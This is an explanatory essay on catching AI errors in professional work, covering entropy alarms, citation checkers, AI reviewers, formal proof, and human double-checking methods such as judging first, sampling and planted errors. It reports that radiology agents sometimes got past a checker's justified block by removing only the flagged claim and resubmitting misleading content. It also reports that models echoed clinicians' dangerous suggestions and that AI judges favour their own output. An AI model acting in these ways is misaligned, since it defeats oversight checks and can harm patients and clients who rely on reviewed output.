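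*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of an answer with meaning *c*, which can be estimated from the share of answers in that group. If *H* is above a chosen limit, the alarm sounds.

Suppose a lawyer asks how much notice a contract requires. Of ten answers, six mean 30 days, three mean 60 days and one means 90 days. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all had different meanings.

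But if the contract requires 60 days and the model misreads the clause in the same way every time, all ten answers will be 30 days, so the entropy will be zero and no alarm will sound. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

Tan and colleagues measured this weakness. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the model's original wrong one. On other errors, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92, the best result of any method that needed no training. On self-consistent errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no right answer can have a lower one.

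More worryingly, they found that across nine models from two families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors per 1,000 answers, and a larger one makes 50 of each. An alarm that catches 80 per cent of the inconsistent errors and none of the others would detect 64 per cent of the small model's errors and 40 per cent of the larger one's. The larger model makes fewer errors, but a silent alarm rules out a smaller share of them.

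Long documents add another difficulty. Once a model has invented a court case, it naturally goes on to invent a judge and a date, and repeated attempts may agree on them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on follow-on fabrications than on the first in a run. Follow-on fabrications outnumbered first ones by nearly four to one overall, but by only about two to one with the largest of the four models, which was still small by current standards. An alarm on the first fabrication could still lead a reader to the rest if the reader checks the whole passage, not just the flagged sentence.

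*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", because it needs no retraining and works with different models. But on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, compared with 0.825 for the best run of a method that combines it with 30 other signals. The combined method's developers made this comparison, but it suggests that a hospital could not assume a score from one set of questions would carry over to its own questions.

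### Declining to answer

A model's refusal to answer is a kind of alarm. Demir's test of legal holdings, in which "none of these" was sometimes the correct answer, can be read as a test of this alarm. The detection rate is how often a model chose "none of these" when the correct holding was not listed, and the false alarm rate is how often it did so when the correct holding was listed. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 questions, 5 per cent of which list no correct holding.

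| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 2% | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 4% | 31 | 40 |
| Jev | 70% | 26% | 35 | 249 |

Jev is a decision model, a recent kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It missed the fewest absent holdings of the ten models tested, but in this example a lawyer would have to check about 200 more false alarms than with Gemini to find four more real gaps. The advantage of a decision model is that users can adjust the probability that triggers an alarm, as engineers can adjust the height of a tank alarm. A firm preparing an appeal might accept more needless searches than one sorting old files.

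Even if a model declines to answer whenever it should, its refusals do not cover other errors. It may choose the wrong holding when the right one is on the list, and the test does not require it to detect that the lawyer has asked the wrong question.

### Checks against records

A citation checker compares AI output with sources outside the model. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for such checkers, mostly from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have drafted them with ChatGPT. They altered some citations and added accounts of case decisions that language models had actually written, which made 1,107 of the 4,499 citations faulty. AI agents then looked for the faults using web searches and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

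The agent with the highest detection rate, based on GPT-5, found 84.4 per cent of the faults, but only 40.8 per cent of its flags were right. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8 found 62.8 per cent, and 76.1 per cent of its flags were right. On an ordinary brief, a smaller share of both agents' flags would be right, because faulty citations are less common there than in the benchmark, where they made up about a quarter of the total. If each flag concerned one citation, the published figures imply that the GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged roughly 40 per cent of the sound citations and Claude Code roughly 6 per cent. With 5 per cent of citations faulty, about one in ten of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be right and about one in three of Claude Code's. A lawyer might well prefer Claude Code, even though it misses more faults.

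The GPT-5 agent caught 95 per cent of misquotations and 83 per cent of misrepresented holdings, but only 53 per cent of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers. Such gaps in the records also caused false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of the 132 correct citations that returned nothing on CourtListener, apparently taking a missing record as proof of an invented case. GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent of them and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. More complete public records would improve the alarm without any change to the model. The agents also found more than ten citation errors that the original human authors had made.

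After finding a cited decision, a checker must still determine whether it supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each of 3,396 short claims was supported, contradicted or absent from the text. The most accurate model was right 97 per cent of the time. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3 per cent of the contradicted claims and 15.4 per cent of those the decision did not address, and wrongly rejected only 2.2 per cent of the supported ones. If 1 per cent of claims were wrong, about 30 per cent of the models' flags would be right, compared with 7 per cent for the alarm in the first table. A checker given the right document can therefore be much more dependable than one that has to search for it.

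Unsupported claims are harder to catch than contradicted ones because there is no conflicting sentence to find. Invented references to other cases were the hardest, and the models caught 72 per cent of them on average. Some models also seem to have filled gaps from their general knowledge of the law. One claim described a conviction as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, while the decision gave only the section number of the statute. Most models accepted the claim, and Demir and Canbaz counted this as an error because the words do not appear in the text. A practising lawyer might well have accepted it too, so the error count depends partly on how strictly one reads. The best-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also helped the researchers build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

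### A second model as reviewer

Asking a second model is attractive when no record can settle the question. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice of holding only when a decision model called pplx-decider made the same choice, and sent the rest to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of questions, at about 1 per cent extra cost. It also raised needless reviews, those in which the correct holding was available, from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, the lawyer avoids 90 wrong citations but does 97 more needless reviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation could reach a court. The trade-off would be worse in ordinary work if the correct holding were missing less often than in the test, where Demir removed it from 31 per cent of questions.

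The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for the larger Llama 3.1-70B. Mehta's coding test looked much less promising, because Llama also failed on nearly all the bugs that GPT-5 never fixed. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted shared wrong answers to factual questions, while Mehta counted bugs that neither model could fix, even if their failed attempts differed. Two models that fail in different ways still disagree, which is enough to raise an alarm even if neither can fix the bug.

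In Demir and Canbaz's benchmark, 290 of the claims were misjudged by at least three of the seven models, but only 8 were misjudged by all seven. A panel of models would therefore catch many of the mistakes that individual models make. It would also produce more false alarms if a single objection were enough to stop a claim.

A second model's internal activity can also help detect errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer. When they added the internal activity of another model reading the same answer, the detector's scores on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This method requires answers already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the models' internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

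The fullest recent test of AI reviewers in professional work is *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). Six AI agents recorded findings, prepared drafts for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans in a simulated hospital system. Most of the 48 invented cases also had a version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outside letter giving the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Before an agent could write to the record, fixed rules checked, for example, whether the cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. In further runs, a language model also compared each entry with all the documents.

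| Safeguards | Attempts with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary system permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a model as checker | 13.2% |

Together, the checks removed about a third of the serious errors, though the improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance. In one case, an agent recording an unexpected blood clot in the lung wrongly added a finding from another examination, along with a note that someone had already communicated that finding. A reader might have concluded that the clot had been communicated too. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination.

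The rules could not check whether a properly filed outside letter was clinically right. With both checks in place, 17.4 per cent of the attempts with misleading documents still ended in a serious error. The agents usually opened the misleading document, and equally often whether or not an error followed, so they had misjudged the information rather than missed it. The checking model read the same documents, so it compared the output with the source of the error. When Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two agents with a much larger checking model, it did no better.

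Eminovic and colleagues also note that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. In their main test, one of the agents was the same model as the checker. Replacing the checker with a different model did not reduce errors in the two agents they retested, so favouritism was probably not the main problem, though the experiment was too small to rule it out.

Only 191 of the 595 actions that the combined checks blocked were wrong. The false alarms did not noticeably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. False alarms are much less of a burden when a machine handles them than when each one interrupts a radiologist. But the agents sometimes responded to a justified alarm as the Delaware lawyer did, removing the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitting the misleading content. A serious error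 remained at the end of 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block. The tests used invented German-language cases in one simulated system, so the error rates may not apply to a real hospital.

### Formal proof

The most dependable alarm available is a proof checker. In a language such as Lean, an author writes each step of a proof in a form that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however plausible the step looks and however rare such errors are.

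On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 197 days to read at one line a second, nonstop. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000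 lines.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The Riemann hypothesis states that if the zeta function ζ(*s*) equals 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, but elsewhere it needs a more elaborate definition. Suppose someone wrote a formal statement that covered only the inputs for which the simple sum works. The function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not help settle the Riemann hypothesis.

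A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. This is far less work than reading the proof, and in this case mathematicians had agreed for generations on what the hypothesis means.

Few other professions have such a statement to start from. A developer could formally prove that the earlier working-days function meets its specification, but if the specification was based on the same misreading of the contract as the tests, the proof would succeed too.

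### Which work can have a dependable alarm

An alarm can be dependable when it checks the AI's output against a correct value or rule that people have reason to trust and that does not come from the AI. Arithmetic and copying figures from a reliable record fully meet this condition. So does mathematics once people agree on the formal statement, and software when its users can state exactly what it must do. Checking whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words can come close if the database is complete. False alarms in all these areas are also easy to resolve, usually by a search, a recalculation or another attempt by the AI.

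Judging whether a decision supports a legal claim is harder, but checkers do fairly well when given the full text, so an alarm can direct a lawyer to the citations that most need reading. The absence of an alarm is not enough reason to skip the others. Confidence scores, repeated answers and second models can similarly help people in medicine and law decide what to read first, but they are weakest when a model makes the same mistake every time or when several models rely on the same misleading document.

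No current alarm reliably catches errors in a prediction of what a court will decide, a diagnosis that no test has confirmed, or a plan that may omit something nobody thought to require. A professional can still let a checker handle the citations and figures in a document and use the time saved to examine the conclusion.

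## Manual work that does not wait for an alarm

An organisation can schedule people to do part of the work by hand, whether or not anything seems wrong. Unlike takeover, this needs no trigger, so it can find errors that no alarm can catch and nobody suspects. Bainbridge suggested something similar, a short period of hands-on control in each shift, though she meant it to preserve skills. She also knew of an automated plant where operators chose to switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

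| Form of manual work | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Cases where the two answers differ | A judgement on every case |
| Independent double reading | Cases where two separate readers differ | A second full reading, and someone to settle differences |
| Redoing a random sample | A high error rate, or a mistake that keeps recurring | The full manual time for each sampled case |
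| Planting known errors | The share of errors that reviewers catch | Preparing realistic errors and removing the ones nobody catches |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who grades a scan before seeing the AI's grade can compare the two. If they differ, the radiologist has a reason to look again, even if the AI's grade would have looked reasonable by itself. Skilled people seem to catch AI errors mainly when they already have the right answer in mind, and grading first makes them form an answer every time.

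Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the idea with 240 trainee teachers in China. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and a panel of experts decided which answers counted as right. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a right final answer were 1.91 times as high in the first group as in the second. For example, if 40 per cent of the second group's answers were right, about 56 per cent of the first group's would be.

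When the recommendation was good, people who had judged first did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.82), though this could be due to chance. Even a small loss would matter, because good advice is usually far more common than it was in the experiment. Suppose an AI system gives bad advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose also that people who see the advice first are right 40 per cent of the time when it is bad and 80 per cent when it is good. At Yan's odds ratios, judging first would add about 8 right answers in the 50 cases with bad advice and lose about 32 in the 950 with good advice.

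In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. They found no overall gain from showing the AI's answer only some of the time. In one experiment, participants saw the answer only if it contradicted the decision they had just made, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when the answer was visible from the start. In another, they could ask for the answer, and did so in 27 per cent of trials. Compared with always seeing it, they did worse when the AI was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the improvement alone was not statistically significant.

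A disagreement also helps only if the person takes it seriously. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its findings from the start, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely revised their decisions and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, their independence had a drawback. Committing to an answer may protect people from bad advice partly by making them harder to persuade.

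Doctors in a larger trial were more willing to revise. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with theirs. Physicians who answered first averaged 75 per cent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 per cent after. Those who saw the analysis first averaged 85 per cent, but the difference between 82 and 85 could be due to chance. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the analysis raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. On those parts, however, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they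 considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they settle on an answer. In studies summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, people who could see AI advice only on request or after a delay relied on it less and performed better, but took longer. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic error among medical students. The trial predates today's AI assistants, so it concerns the students' own reasoning, not their response to AI advice. It suggests that telling people to think first may not improve their own answers. If so, judging first would help mainly by giving them an answer to compare with the AI's.

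### Keeping the AI's answer independent

That comparison is worth little if the AI system has already received the person's answer. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's views. The researchers examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the system answered second, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. When it answered first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case in only 3 per cent of cases.

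A physician who saw three familiar diagnoses on the list would naturally have taken them as confirmation, although the model may only have repeated them. The sample was small and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same tendency in newer models. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78 per cent of the clinician's proposed steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting,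 repeated 11 per cent.

Hospitals can easily avoid most of this problem by giving the model only the case and comparing its answer with the clinician's afterwards. Showing the model the clinician's reasoning after that can still help, since good reasoning made all 21 configurations more likely to list the correct diagnosis. But once the model has seen that reasoning, its agreement with the clinician is much weaker evidence that both are right.

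### Independent double reading

In independent double reading, two readers examine the same case without seeing each other's answers, and someone else settles any difference. Both readers may be people, or one may be an AI system. Their disagreement identifies a suspect case without anyone having to know the right answer beforehand. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a software version of this method in the flap controls of the Airbus A310. Two separately written programs ran on different processors, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish railway signals controlled by two programs turned red when the programs disagreed. Engineers could make both systems safe without establishing which program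 was right.

When two readers disagree, a doctor usually has to choose between their answers, which can be difficult. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that studies of medical second opinions show repeat expert review can change both diagnosis and treatment, but researchers cannot always establish which opinion was more accurate. Double reading therefore identifies cases that need more attention but may not resolve them. It also takes a second professional's time on every case, including the great majority in which both readers are right.

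The gain depends on the readers making different mistakes. If each misses 10 per cent of cancers and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 1 per cent. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programs, which students at two universities wrote separately from the same specification for a missile-defence system. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

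The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 of the others were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one point, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities from the specification beforehand and did not think the specification had caused the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead people working separately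 to make mistakes in the same places.

AI-written programs also share faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the same missile-defence specification and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected by chance. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs to 131, from 387 for a single program. But much of that gain came from outvoting one very faulty program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173.

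In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among programs across 224 smaller problems achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. This partial independence was still useful, but counting readers or models greatly overstates the protection they give.

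### Errors that the clinician and the model share

Amoei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a clinician and a language model. In their invented example, the two separately diagnose the same 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent, or about 7 cases in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15, about twice as many.

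The clinician and the model disagree in the 140 cases where only one of them is wrong. In the 15 cases where both are wrong, they also disagree if they give different wrong diagnoses, and someone may look again. But if they give the same wrong diagnosis, each answer seems to confirm the other.

If all 15 shared errors match in this way, comparing the answers flags 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80 per cent, a detection rate few reviewers would reach by reading the model's answer alone. It also flags 80 cases that the model got right, so whoever settles the 140 disagreements has to be right more than 57 per cent of the time to improve on the model. The first clinician was right in only 60 of them, or 43 per cent, so always using that clinician's answer would produce more errors than always using the model's.

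Amoei and colleagues therefore advise sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. If the second clinician is right in 80 per cent of the 140 disagreements, 28 errors remain. Adding the 15 errors shared by the model and the first clinician gives 43, compared with 75 for the model alone and 95 for the first clinician alone.

People and AI assistants can plausibly share more errors than chance would predict. In the dermatology study of the assistant CORA, CORA and the physician answering alone were both wrong in 44 of 736 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent. The physicians all answered the same 16 questions, so a few hard ones may explain the excess. A person may still be a better second reader than another model. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which errors differed more between physicians and models than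 between one model and another.

They propose that hospitals measure the overlap before adopting a model, using a paired-error audit. Clinicians record their diagnoses and plans without AI, the model receives the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard chosen in advance. The evaluators then fill in the four cells of the table for the hospital's own cases, because overall accuracy can hide whether the model catches clinicians' mistakes or repeats them. Finally, they repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because people may start deferring to it.

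The audit is difficult because it needs many cases. Suppose a hospital accepts a model only if the audit shows that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. A smaller audit can still reveal a large overlap, as in the example, but it can rarely show that there is none. Someone must also establish the right diagnosis for every case. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

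### Redoing a random sample

When redoing every case would cost too much, an organisation can pick a random sample and have people redo those cases without seeing the AI's results. If 5 per cent of all results are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is 0.95^*n*. For 59 results this is just under 5 per cent, so a sample of that size has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If only 1 per cent of results are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299, and at 0.1 per cent it requires 2,995.

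An error in the sample shows that something is wrong with the process but does not identify the other bad results. If an AI system has produced 10,000 results and 500 are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain about 3 of the errors, leaving about 497 unidentified. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since 3 errors in 59 results are consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 14 per cent.

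Sampling is more useful when many errors have the same cause. The faulty working-days function was wrong for every notice that arrived on a weekday. A clerk who counted the days by hand for one of those notices could have exposed the fault, and correcting the function would then have fixed all later counts. If a language model misjudges different contracts for different reasons, correcting one error leaves the others in place, and the firm would have to redo the whole batch or accept the remaining errors.

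The figure of 59 also assumes that the person redoing the work gets the right answer whenever the AI is wrong. If the person gives the same wrong answer as the AI in one out of five of those cases, the sample has to grow to 74.

Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers check cases with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or rare conditions, instead of a fixed share of all cases. That should find more errors per hour if the signs are informative, but it misses errors that have no warning sign. Random selection can catch those too. If the sample comes from work that reviewers have already approved, it also shows how many errors they miss, a figure that most studies of AI scribes lack.

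### Planting known errors

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, not how well the AI system performs. In airport screening, software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A law firm could similarly put a false quotation into some drafts, as long as someone removed it before filing if the reviewer missed it. Researchers also test radiologists this way, by deliberately giving them wrong suggestions.

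The detection rate for planted errors can help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors (60 per cent) and also find 12 real ones, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors, so about 8 remain. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could be from about 39 to 78 per cent.

The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to notice. In each block of their face-matching test, Kokje and colleagues included an obvious error in which the AI called a man's face and a woman's face a match. This was a good way to identify inattentive participants, but a reviewer could catch every error of that kind and still accept a plausible misreading of a contract. People also can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of.

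Planting errors to measure how well reviewers catch them also changes how they review. Rare errors are easier to miss, so adding 40 errors to a set of 1,000 drafts that already contains 10 should make reviewers more alert. The measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate without planting, and reviewers might become less alert again once the planting stopped.

Planted errors could also make users trust the AI system less, which was Bainbridge's objection to artificially making a computer fail more often. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling reviewers immediately after each decision on a planted error that it was a test, so that they do not blame the AI system. But with four tests for every real error, reviewers may start to doubt correct results or dismiss a real error as another test, so the false alarm rate needs as much attention as the detection rate.

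### Whether duplicated work cancels the time AI saves

The main objection to scheduled manual work is that people use AI to avoid doing the work by hand. If a lawyer needs three hours to write a memo and one hour to review an AI-written one, doing both takes four hours, an hour more than working without AI. The extra work can also reduce quality. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

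This objection is strong against full double reading but weaker against recording a short judgement. The radiologists in Fogliato's study took about as long when they had to decide before seeing the AI's findings as when they saw the findings from the start. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case and the others 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent. Reading the case probably takes much of the time in such tasks, and a careful reviewer has to do that anyway.

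Writing a whole memo takes much longer than naming a diagnosis, but a lawyer needs only brief notes to compare with the AI's memo. In ten minutes, the lawyer could note the likely answer, the main authorities and the facts that could change the outcome, and so form an independent view of the conclusion. At $300 an hour, the notes would cost $50. If they helped the lawyer catch two extra serious errors in every 100 memos, each catch would cost $2,500, which is cheap if an error could lose the client's case. If the AI system improved until the notes helped catch only one extra error in 1,000 memos, each catch would cost $50,000.

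Judging first is therefore easiest to justify when a wrong result could do serious harm before anyone notices, no record can settle the question, and forming a judgement takes little longer than reading the case. Diagnosis from a scan often meets these conditions, as does deciding what a program should return in a few important cases. A developer who writes down the expected results before seeing the AI's code can reuse them as tests. A full second reading makes sense for fewer decisions, such as whether to begin a dangerous treatment, where even a rare error can be irreversible.

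A random sample is more reasonable for routine notes and letters produced in large numbers. Redoing 59 notes at ten minutes each takes about ten hours, whether the hospital produces 1,000 notes a month or 100,000. Planted errors also suit this work, because reviewers see enough similar items for the results to be meaningful. For citations, arithmetic and other details that a computer can check against a reliable record, an automatic check takes less work than any of these methods.

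These calculations leave out the value of practice. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer practises, on every case, the judgement they would need if they later had to take over from it. This practice could justify some duplicated work even when that work catches few errors, but none of these trials followed people long enough to show whether judging first preserves their skill.
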